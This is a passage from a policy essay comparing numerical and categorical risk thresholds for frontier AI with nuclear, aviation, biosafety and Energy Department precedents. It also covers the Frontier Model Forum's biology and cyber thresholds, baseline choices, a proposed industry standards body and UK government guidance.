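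Absolute limits still require a baseline, although the argument against relative limits is strong. Anderson-Samways and colleagues define the added risk as the chance of a catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI, so an assessor still has to judge what would have been possible without it. Some assessors might estimate the number of extra attacks directly, while others might estimate how much a model improves attackers' chances and multiply that by the existing risk.

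Suppose an assessor takes the second route and finds that a model makes a biological catastrophe 10% more likely. With a baseline of 1% a year, the model adds a risk of 10^-3 a year, which is ten times a limit of 10^-4. With a baseline of 0.08%, it adds 8 × 10^-5 and stays under the limit. A company would therefore gain from choosing a low baseline, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would have gained from a high one. A standards body could remove both incentives by publishing one baseline for everyone to use, although it would have to defend the figure with evidence as thin as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's.

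### Separate limits for each type of risk

Anderson-Samways and colleagues also wanted a separate limit for each type of risk, such as biological misuse and cyber misuse. A "significant" increase might look very different in the two fields and would almost certainly call for different precautions. Anthropic already tested some dangerous abilities separately, but its boundaries were hard to translate into a measure of harm, such as an expected number of deaths. For autonomous replication, the boundary was passing half of a set of tasks in at least one attempt out of ten.

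Separate limits make precautions easier to target, but the risks they allow add up, as the US rocket-launch rules illustrate. Anderson-Samways and colleagues did not set an overall limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the total level of risk that society will accept from AI systems, though it also allows different thresholds for different fields. A standard with both an overall limit and separate limits would have to set the total first, then divide it between types of risk and between developers.

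### Choosing a number from the range

A range of six orders of magnitude gives a company little guidance. A company that chose 10^-4 could let its model become a million times riskier than a competitor that chose 10^-10 could before having to apply the same safeguards. Anderson-Samways and colleagues presented the suggestion as very early, and thought the Czech limit might be unrealistic for many facilities. The range is more useful for ruling out thresholds that are clearly too lenient, such as Anthropic's draft, than for picking a good one.

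The later survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found a similar spread. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a frequency of 10^-4 a year as unacceptable and 10^-6 as acceptable, while the Swiss figures are 10^-9 and 10^-11. Part of the spread comes from the slope of the line, which determines how quickly the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. São Paulo's rule allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 10,000 years, and its slope of −1 gives 10^-6 a year for 1,000 deaths. The Dutch slope of −2 would give 10^-8 from the same starting point. In 1978 the Dutch province of Groningen proposed treating accidents with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable however rare they were.

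The range also reflects less independent thought than the number of countries in the survey suggests. Rose and colleagues found that most of them had started from British or Dutch limits and changed them slightly. The IAPS suggestion sets the two limits a factor of 100 apart, but not everyone does. In Rio de Janeiro the gap is a factor of ten, and the Dutch government abolished its lower limit in 1993 so that companies would keep reducing risk even when it was already small.

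The 10^-4 figure may not transfer well to AI because of how it was set. It came from a study of Canvey Island, a British site with many chemical and petrochemical plants, where the government and the public had examined the risk at length and decided that it was just tolerable. Regulators then made that level a general limit. An AI standard could copy the number, but nobody has held an equivalent debate about AI.

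Anderson-Samways and colleagues say that the UK later made this limit ten times stricter, but Rose and colleagues say that the regulator had two limits by 2008, with the older figure applying to several sites together and one ten times lower applying to a single site. Whoever sets an AI standard would also have to choose the scale at which a limit applies. The Federal Railroad Administration's report recommends counting the risk along a whole railway route, because dividing it by distance could make a long route look safer than a short one with the same expected deaths. By the same logic, an AI limit should cover all of a model's use rather than each conversation or customer separately.

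That report also explains that calculations can estimate a risk, but no mathematical model can determine whether the risk is acceptable. It rejected a cost-benefit calculation, partly because that would mean putting a price on a human life, and instead adapted an existing standard for natural gas facilities whose limits were in the middle of the range. By contrast, according to Koessler and colleagues, shipping regulators used airline revenue to calculate how much benefit aviation produces for each death, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since benefits such as scientific advances may not show up in a company's revenue.

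### Risk before and after safeguards

Anderson-Samways and colleagues apply their numbers to the risk a model would pose without safeguards, as they explain in a footnote. Other industries generally limit residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The Canvey Island figure, for example, included the effect of measures to reduce the risk. The IAPS numbers are therefore stricter in one way, because a model could count as ASL-4 even if safeguards kept its residual risk well below the limit.

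Capability thresholds can also be too lenient. Suppose a model would cause a catastrophe once every ten years without safeguards, a risk of 10^-1 a year. If the company classes it as ASL-4 and applies safeguards that prevent 99% of the harm, the remaining risk is 10^-3 a year. That is ten times the highest tolerance in the survey, even though the company has followed the threshold correctly. A model with an initial risk of 2 × 10^-4 a year would get the same classification and safeguards, and its remaining risk would be 2 × 10^-6.

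Measuring risk before safeguards makes sense for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but a standard would also need a limit on the risk that remains after they are applied. Anderson-Samways and colleagues partly recognised this. They praised Anthropic for treating mitigation as a matter of reaching a target, and said that companies should keep reducing risk until it falls below a preset threshold, but did not say what that threshold should be.

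Campos and colleagues fill this gap by applying the tolerance to the risk that remains after safeguards. Once a company knows how dangerous a model is and how much risk is tolerable, it can work out how effective the safeguards must be. In the example above, with a tolerance of 10^-4, the safeguards would have to prevent at least 99.9% of the harm.

### What later work kept

Later proposals have kept the idea of numerical limits more than the specific numbers. Campos and colleagues cite the IAPS report when they argue that companies should eventually express their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. In the meantime, they would accept a numerical probability and a description of the harm, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is 1,000 times the highest figure in the survey, although the two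 are not directly comparable because such damage need not kill anyone.

They also want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, they say companies should consult the public, publish their own limits and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. The surveyed range would therefore be less binding than Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed, since a company could go outside it if it explained why. Koessler and colleagues, writing three months after the IAPS report, discussed what to consider when choosing a limit but did not recommend a figure.

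Companies have been slow to adopt even the general idea. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave a second framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework described dangerous capabilities but not how much risk the developer would accept. The assessors recommended stating a maximum for each type of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity. Anderson-Samways and colleagues had asked for something close to this 21 months earlier.

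Anthropic has dropped its higher safety levels, so a numerical limit would now have to apply to thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's biological threshold is closer to the form IAPS proposed because it refers to expected harm, but it also lacks a numerical limit.

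## How nuclear, aviation and biosafety authorities set common limits

A limit such as 10^-4 a year is of little use to an inspector until someone has worked out what to measure. Nuclear and aviation regulators spent many years doing this by estimating probabilities. The authorities for biological laboratories and for the US government's own nuclear sites instead sort hazards into categories, so an assessor can classify a facility without estimating how likely an accident is.

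### Nuclear power

Since 1954, US law has required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear reactors, but Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. Until 1975 there was no full method for calculating a reactor's risk, so engineers planned for a set of hypothetical accidents and made pessimistic assumptions about each. In May 1979, weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, an expert committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended numerical safety goals.

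The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes how the goals then developed. The committee drafted a first set in 1980. The NRC held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, invited public comment on its own draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years, and adopted a final policy in August 1986. The policy starts with two qualitative aims. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways of generating electricity.

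The commissioners then chose 0.1% as their measure of these aims. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC thought this low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry, but added that a risk above the 0.1% limit would not necessarily be significant.

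Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these percentages into yearly risks of 5 × 10^-7 for prompt death and 2 × 10^-6 for death from cancer. The figures imply that an average American has about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator instead uses a range, treating a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10^-4 and broadly acceptable below 10^-6.

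Engineers cannot easily check a plant against a death rate, because that rate depends on the weather, where people live and how quickly they evacuate. The NRC therefore looked for limits on events at the plant itself, such as core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to start breaking down. In 1980, its advisory committee had proposed a core damage goal of 10^-4 per reactor per year. The commissioners left this goal out of the 1986 policy, but in 1990 they called it a "very useful" benchmark.

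The second limit took longer to set. The 1986 policy suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but did not define "large". NRC staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they stopped because they had concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1997 they proposed limiting large early releases instead, meaning those that happen before people nearby can evacuate effectively and that could cause prompt harm to their health. They used existing risk studies of real plants to find the frequency that would satisfy the objective for prompt deaths, and set the limit at 10^-5 a year.

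If a large early release has a probability of 10^-5 a year, the plant meets the 5 × 10^-7 objective as long as a neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is no more than 5%. A plant with a core damage frequency of 10^-4 a year would meet the release limit if its containment building failed early in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. Engineers can estimate both frequencies with a probabilistic risk assessment, which starts from events such as a burst pipe or a power cut and combines the failure rates of the pumps, valves and backup systems that should deal with them.

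Engineers got a pair of limits they could calculate 18 years after the committee's first recommendation. The commissioners never added these limits to the policy itself. They rejected a revised text in 2001, and the policy's wording has not changed since 1986.

They also did not make the goals a condition of a licence, saying in 1990 that the calculations were still too uncertain for that. NRC staff mainly use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether a proposed safety upgrade is worth requiring. Koessler and colleagues cite this as an unusual case of a regulator using risk thresholds to choose safety measures, which is close to what they recommend for AI.

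The caution about licences seems justified. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, compared two Tennessee plants with the same reactor design and owner. The owner originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. Sister plants can differ in real ways, but a correction that large reflects a change in the analysis.

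### Aviation

US rules require that any failure likely to kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as a probability of about 10^-9 (one in a billion) per flight hour. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft makers, traces the number to British regulators, who began the work in the 1960s for Concorde.

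They started from experience, which suggested about one severe accident per million flight hours, or 10^-6. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, so they allowed all such faults together a probability of 10^-7. Adding up every possible hazard to check this total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

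10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

Two of the three inputs were rough guesses. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total risk would be three times what the regulators intended. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The figures apply to one failure condition at a time, and only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically. The FAA also says they are not goals for the accident rate.

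Each step down in severity allows a failure to be 100 times more frequent. The limit is about 10^-7 for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of people, and 10^-5 for a "major" one, which might injure passengers or greatly increase the crew's workload.

Suppose three independent computers can each control the aircraft, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. The chance of losing all three is 10^-9, which is just within the limit. But if all three draw power from one supply that fails once in a million hours, the chance is about 1,000 times higher. The FAA guards against this with a non-numerical rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It also does not accept a calculated 10^-9 as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

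The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and largely aligned its guidance with Europe's later that decade. But European regulators had a separate "hazardous" category, which the FAA did not formally add until August 2024. Its changes that year drew on advice an industry working group gave in 2010.

### Biosafety levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe four biosafety levels in a manual first published in 1984. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for those that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard, and Level 3 is for those that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for those that are often fatal, may spread through the air in a laboratory and have no available vaccine or treatment.

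Each level adds working practices, equipment and building features to those of the level below. At Level 3, staff handle organisms inside ventilated cabinets, and air flows into the laboratory from the corridor so that it does not carry microbes out. At Level 4, staff either wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into a sealed cabinet.

The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. An assessor considers how the organism spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, how severe the disease is and whether doctors can treat it. The assessor then considers whether the planned work could create a fine spray or involve large or concentrated amounts of the organism. For example, a laboratory can usually test blood from patients with HIV at Level 2, but should use Level 3 practices to grow the virus in large quantities. During the COVID-19 pandemic,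 the CDC accepted Level 2 for routine diagnostic tests and recommended Level 3 for growing the coronavirus.

None of this requires anyone to state an acceptable probability of escape or infection. Experts set the tolerance implicitly when they judge that a given set of precautions is good enough for a given hazard. The manual is advisory, and the laboratory and its institution's biosafety committee usually make the decision for a particular project. Anthropic's ASLs also lacked a stated probability.

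Categories were quicker to set up than the nuclear limits. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, and the NIH published guidelines with four levels of physical containment the next year. But nobody can tell from a laboratory's level how many accidents to expect, or whether Level 3 work on one organism is as safe as Level 3 work on another.

### Nuclear hazard categories

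The US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear weapons plants and research sites, sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accident could reach. Category 1 facilities could cause significant harm beyond the site, Category 2 facilities across the site, and Category 3 facilities only in the immediate area. Category 3 facilities may use a simpler safety analysis, and those below Category 3 are exempt from the department's safety analysis rules. A 2026 plan for a federal AI hazard scale copies these categories.

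The largest research, test and production reactors are automatically Category 1. For most other facilities, an assessor compares how much of each radioactive material is on site with a published threshold. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sets the Category 2 threshold at the amount that would give a person just under 300 metres away a dose of 1 rem in an accident. For Category 3, the dose is 10 rem at 30 metres. For comparison, the international limit for workers that the department's method drew on was 5 rem a year.

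The department works backwards from a dose of 1 rem to find each Category 2 threshold. It makes assumptions about what fraction of the material would get into the air, how much the air would dilute it, how fast a person breathes and how much radiation each inhaled unit delivers. Multiplying these gives the dose per unit of material on site, and dividing 1 rem by that dose gives the threshold. The threshold is 73.7 curies (a measure of radioactivity) for plutonium-238 and about 258,000 curies for cobalt-60.

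If a facility holds several materials, the assessor expresses each as a fraction of its threshold and adds the fractions. A building with 50 curies of plutonium-238 and 100,000 curies of cobalt-60 scores 0.68 + 0.39 = 1.07. Since the total is above 1, the building belongs in Category 2, although neither material would put it there alone. This calculation is a quick screen, and an assessor can later adjust the thresholds if, for instance, an accident at that facility would release more or less material than the department assumed.

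The assessor never estimates the probability of an accident. The method looks more objective than biosafety levels because it starts from a measured quantity, but facilities can still end up in the wrong category. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2021), a federal oversight body, complained in a letter to the department that contractors could choose between three versions of the method. The regulation required them to categorise facilities "consistent with" the original 1992 standard, and the department took this to allow any version that kept the same basic approach.

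One version came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Its Category 2 thresholds for several common materials were two to three times higher than those in the 2018 standard. The 2018 standard used the chemical form of each material that gives the largest dose when inhaled, while the agency's version used a default form. With the higher thresholds, the building in the example, with the same contents, scores only 0.28 + 0.13 = 0.41, so it drops to Category 3 and qualifies for the simpler safety analysis.

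The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also found that the 1992 standard described its method incorrectly. The department had based the Category 3 thresholds on figures that limited the dose to individual organs as well as to the whole body, but the text mentioned only the whole body. Officials who later recalculated the thresholds followed the text, so the new thresholds were more lenient for many materials. If an AI standard published its thresholds without the full reasoning, people who later revised them could make the same mistake.

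### How well the precedents fit AI

The table compares the four precedents.

| Precedent | Who chose the tolerance | What an assessor works out | Basis | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety goals | NRC commissioners, after public comment | Yearly frequency of core damage and of a large early release | Estimated probabilities | Recommended 1979, adopted 1986, release limit proposed 1997 |
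| Aviation limit | British regulators, followed by the FAA | Probability per flight hour of each failure condition | Estimated probabilities, with design rules | Begun in the 1960s, adopted in the US in 1982 |
| Biosafety levels | CDC and NIH experts | Hazards of the organism and the procedure | Categories | NIH guidelines 1976, joint manual 1984 |
| Energy Department hazard categories | Department of Energy | Quantity of each radioactive material | Categories, with thresholds calculated from a dose | First standard 1992, revised 2018 |

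Aviation regulators could start from an observed accident rate, but AI has no similar record for catastrophes. Nuclear engineers had also seen few serious accidents, but they could estimate the risk from the failure rates of ordinary parts. An AI risk model also breaks a catastrophe into steps, such as a terrorist deciding to build a weapon, obtaining the materials and avoiding detection, but most of these steps depend on human choices. Even in aviation, which has a long record of pilot behaviour, the FAA says calculating the probability of crew errors is not currently feasible.

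The history of nuclear power partly supports those at the OECD workshop who thought AI was not too new for numerical limits. In 1967 a British engineer, F. R. Farmer, proposed a limit based on the frequency and size of radioactive releases, eight years before anyone published a full method for estimating reactor risk. But regulators could not apply such limits until the methods existed, and in 1990 the NRC still did not trust the results enough to base a plant's license on them. It therefore makes sense to discuss early how much risk from AI is tolerable, but a binding numerical test would be premature.

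An aircraft also has known functions, so engineers can list the ways it might fail catastrophically, but the list for a general-purpose AI model has no obvious end. The FAA faces a smaller version of this problem with escape slides and emergency lighting. So many circumstances can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate the probability of a given scenario, so the FAA exempts this equipment from the probability limits and requires specific design features or reliability tests instead. Because testing cannot cover every state of a complex system, the FAA also lets manufacturers of such systems rely on a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. AI regulators could likewise require particular safeguards where they cannot estimate the risk, and aviation practice would support this better than it would support copying the 10^-9 figure.

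AI also changes faster than aviation or nuclear power. The FAA approves a type of aircraft that may fly for decades, and a manufacturer that modifies it must check whether the original safety assessment still applies. New AI models arrive so often that a process as slow as the NRC's, which took 18 years, could not keep their tests up to date. But the tolerable level of risk need not change so quickly. The 10^-9 limit has stayed in place since the Concorde era while aircraft systems changed enormously, and the Department of Energy kept its 1 rem and 10 rem doses when it recalculated its thresholds with newer science. An AI authority could similarly fix a tolerable risk for many years and revise the tests for it every few months.

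The analogy is hardest to apply to deliberate misuse. In 1983 the NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, and said only that it would do everything necessary to keep them very low. The FAA also excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider in their safety analyses. The two precedents that use probabilities therefore leave out the kind of harm that AI developers' biological and cyber thresholds mainly address. Biosafety levels also deal mostly with accidents, and the United States has separate security rules for the most dangerous pathogens.

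The Department of Energy's categories avoid part of this difficulty, because the dose from a given release is the same whether an accident or a saboteur caused it. Capability thresholds are similar because they don't depend on how many people will try to misuse a model. Categories are therefore a more natural starting point than probabilities for AI misuse, at least until someone can estimate the number of attackers with some confidence.

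Physics can be used to calculate the dose from a quantity of plutonium. The EU's compute threshold also counts a quantity, but no comparable relationship connects training operations to deaths. Test scores are closer to the danger, but they do not add up the way fractions of a radioactive threshold do. A model that is halfway to designing a pathogen and halfway to explaining how to produce it may be useless to an attacker, or it may supply the two pieces of help the attacker lacked.

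## The Frontier Model Forum's work on common thresholds

Official authorities set the limits for nuclear plants and aircraft, but AI developers have looked for common thresholds through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety and intend to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

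Members fund the Forum through fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Each member has a seat on the board, and there are no outside directors. Judging by their titles, four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs.

The Forum's stated role is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. Its mission does not oblige members to adopt the thresholds it publishes, and they still write their own. The Forum can arrange firmer commitments, as it did in March 2025, when its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. It has announced no such agreement on thresholds.

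### One core threshold for biology

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) described an emerging consensus on one core threshold. A model crosses it by "significantly enabling human individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" to acquire, make or use a biological threat, "compared to other available resources". The Forum reached this wording by comparing its members' frameworks and consulting specialists from universities, industry and government.

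The Forum also gives a slightly different version of the threshold, which a model crosses if its knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully cut the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. A model can cross the threshold under one version but not the other. For example, a model might halve the time novices spend on a procedure without bringing them much closer to a weapon, because they still fail at the same later step.

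The Forum wants companies to use the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or extra safeguards, because information alone may not give an attacker access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. A model that crosses the threshold may therefore still be acceptable to release.

The Frontier Model Forum doubts that any single test can settle whether a model has crossed, and recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together. It lists five abilities that would be strong indicators:

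- generating or judging ideas for a biological threat through expert-level reasoning, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping to design and formulate a weapon, for instance by troubleshooting a protocol
- helping to release it
- carrying out biological research autonomously

The Forum recommends that a company ask, for each ability, whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. It also recommends different methods for different abilities, such as benchmarks for autonomous research and trials with human participants for troubleshooting.

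The Forum sets no pass mark for any of the indicators, and says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would be enough. Two companies could therefore follow its advice and disagree. One might decide that a model had crossed the threshold because it was excellent at troubleshooting, while the other might wait until the model could also help with materials. Some of the indicators also fit the threshold loosely. The ability to predict the results of unpublished experiments, for example, is more useful to a scientist than to the novice the threshold describes.

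Each company also decides how much help is "significant", and the Forum accepts that this makes results harder to compare. Companies choose their own baselines too. Members fully agree only that help for low-skilled attackers matters, although several also have thresholds for help to experts. Companies rank even the agreed threshold differently. In May 2025, Microsoft put help for low-skilled attackers in its top tier, "critical", while OpenAI put help for novices one tier lower, at "high".

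Four months later, Google DeepMind published a new definition that still described attackers by their resources rather than their expertise. The Forum had found that its members' policies were similar but had not produced a text they all adopted.

### Two thresholds for cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* followed in February 2026. Besides covering tests and safeguards, it describes an emerging consensus on two core thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and the second if it can complete an attack from start to finish without human intervention.

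The members' own definitions offer little support for the first of these. In January 2026, only Microsoft's definition referred to low-skilled attackers. Amazon's assumed an attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, and the other four companies' didn't mention skill.

Members agree more about automation, but the Forum describes that threshold inconsistently. In one passage it means automating a complete attack, and in another, automating or scaling up "portions or the entirety" of one. A model that could only search networks for weak points might meet the second definition but not the first. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about, as a major warning sign, but the Forum did not make it a core threshold.

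Members also use different tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited for cyber abilities. Seven were cited by only one member each, and the other two by no more than three. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that companies would struggle to compare scores. Even when they run similar hacking exercises, they give their models different tools and prompts, which the Forum says makes the results hard to compare.

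The February report therefore describes practice and does not define a threshold that an outsider could apply. The Forum still listed what "significantly enable" means and how much evidence is needed as open questions, as it had for biology nine months earlier. It also declined to recommend a particular combination of safeguards. The closest it came to a common procedure was to suggest using training compute to select models for attention, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities had changed materially. It did not name a reference model.

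### Dangerous abilities and acceptable releases

The core thresholds for biology and cyberattacks are capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls enabling capability thresholds. Once a model crosses one, the company uses an acceptable training or deployment threshold to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or release it.

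Suppose a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure and has therefore crossed the enabling capability threshold. The company adds filters, restricts access and tests whether people can get round these measures. It then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. The risk might be acceptable if customers can use the model only through the company's servers, but not if the company plans to publish the weights.

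Forum members describe the acceptable level of residual risk only in words. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Amazon asks whether they appropriately mitigate it, for example by preventing malicious people from reliably getting a model to use the dangerous capability. The IAPS proposal had no limit on residual risk. A company would set one when judging its safeguards, but the Forum does not suggest a number. The Forum adds that this judgement depends partly on how resilient society is, which two companies could easily assess differently.

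### Fixed and moving baselines

The size of a model's effect depends on the baseline a company compares it with. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, with a moving one that includes whatever other developers have since released.

In an invented example, a group of novices has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon with the tools of 2023, and a company must add safeguards if its model raises that chance by more than one percentage point. Ten companies then release models in turn, each of which adds 0.8 points. With a moving baseline, none of the companies has to add safeguards, but the novices' chance rises to 9%, a gradual increase that the Forum calls "risk creep". With the 2023 baseline, the second model would need safeguards because it would bring the total increase to 1.6 points.

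A fixed baseline can penalise a careful developer. Suppose a careless company releases a model without safeguards, raising the chance of harm from 1% to 5%. A careful company with an equally capable model would still have to pay for protections and perhaps delay its launch, although attackers could use the unprotected model instead. The Forum says developers might not be able to sustain a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards. It also objects that threats change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

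Moving baselines also treat companies unequally. The careless company added four points of risk, but a company that released an equally capable model afterwards would add almost none. A company near a threshold could therefore benefit from letting a competitor go first.

The table shows how members handled the problem in mid-2025.

| Member | What it compared a model with | Effect of other developers' releases |
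|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | Could relax safeguards if a similar model was out without them, but only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, it disclosed the change and it stayed more protective |
| Anthropic | Online resources of 2023 | Could reconsider safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but had to stay more cautious and argue for regulation |
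| Google DeepMind | No baseline in its biological threshold | Could adopt fewer measures if others did not adopt them, and lower security if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including models with public weights | Raised the baseline |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Raised the baseline |
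| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Raised the baseline if publicly available |

OpenAI and Anthropic used a fixed baseline to judge a model's abilities but could take competitors into account when choosing safeguards. This is better than letting competitors affect both, because the company must still recognise that its model is dangerous before relaxing its safeguards. But a promise to stay more protective than a competitor requires little if the competitor has almost no protections. OpenAI's condition about overall risk helps less than it seems to, since a second dangerous model may add little risk once the first is freely available.

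The Forum's main objection to a fixed baseline is that careful developers would fall behind the others, which is an argument for a common standard. If every developer had to use the 2023 baseline, the careful ones would not be at that disadvantage. A standard that applied to only some developers would solve only part of the problem.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests, more modestly, that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the industry's current level and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This might keep standards from falling, but it would treat the current level as acceptable without showing that it is. Companies would also have to share more than they agreed to in March 2025, because the three categories in that agreement do not include safeguards.

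### The Forum as a standard setter

The Forum's members have access to unreleased models, full test results and records of attempted misuse, which outsiders usually lack. The Forum also supports work that others can use. A research fund it now manages paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.

The Forum can also publish quickly. Its biosafety brief appeared less than two years after the Forum began, while the NRC took 18 years, although the NRC ended up with numbers and the Forum did not. The Forum's *Publications* page lists papers from March to July 2026 on AI agents, incident reporting and other subjects, but none devoted to thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its higher biological threshold during those months.

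The Forum's members fund it and control its board, and they have a commercial interest in looser thresholds because stricter ones would make them pay for safeguards sooner. A body that publishes only what its members agree on is also unlikely to propose a threshold much stricter than its most reluctant member would accept. Self-interest may not explain all the vagueness, since independent researchers have not agreed on a number either.

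More than a dozen companies had published frameworks by June 2025, but only six of them were members of the Forum. Because the Forum requires a track record on safety, it excludes the careless developers whose releases would shift a moving baseline the most.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google, two other Forum members, to create a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to launch it by early 2027 and model it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no details of its enforcement powers.

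The plan has divided the Forum's members. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it. The new body would also decide which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Some in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to competitors.

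Competition law may limit what either body can do. In September, Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported a lawsuit that accuses the four companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown that reduced the value of subscriptions. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. A shared threshold could also require several competitors to delay their products, though the case is not about thresholds.

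AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. Whether companies need an exemption at all is in dispute, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that question to its contributors in November. Describing existing practice is probably much safer legally than agreeing to withhold models, which gives the Forum another reason not to go beyond description.

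The Frontier Model Forum does not claim the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. In June 2025 it wrote that the final decision on trading risks against benefits "requires inclusive public discourse", a wide range of contributors and suitable governance. In its cyber report, it again said that developers could not settle this alone, and named policymakers among those who should contribute. The Forum also suggests that a consensus on what counts as "significant" help would be useful, and calls for more collaboration across the industry to define such terms. But deciding how much help is too much also means deciding how much risk the public should bear.

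## The UK government and the Seoul promise of shared thresholds

If developers cannot settle alone how much risk is acceptable, governments have to take part. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Britain co-hosted the summit and had already published advice on what a usable threshold looks like.

### What DSIT asked of companies

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The guidance describes nine kinds of safety practice. The first is "responsible capability scaling", which Anderson-Samways and colleagues used as the standard for judging Anthropic's first policy. Under this practice, a company links triggers to precautions and is ready to pause if the precautions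 are not in place. DSIT calls all these triggers "risk thresholds", even those that depend on what a model can do.

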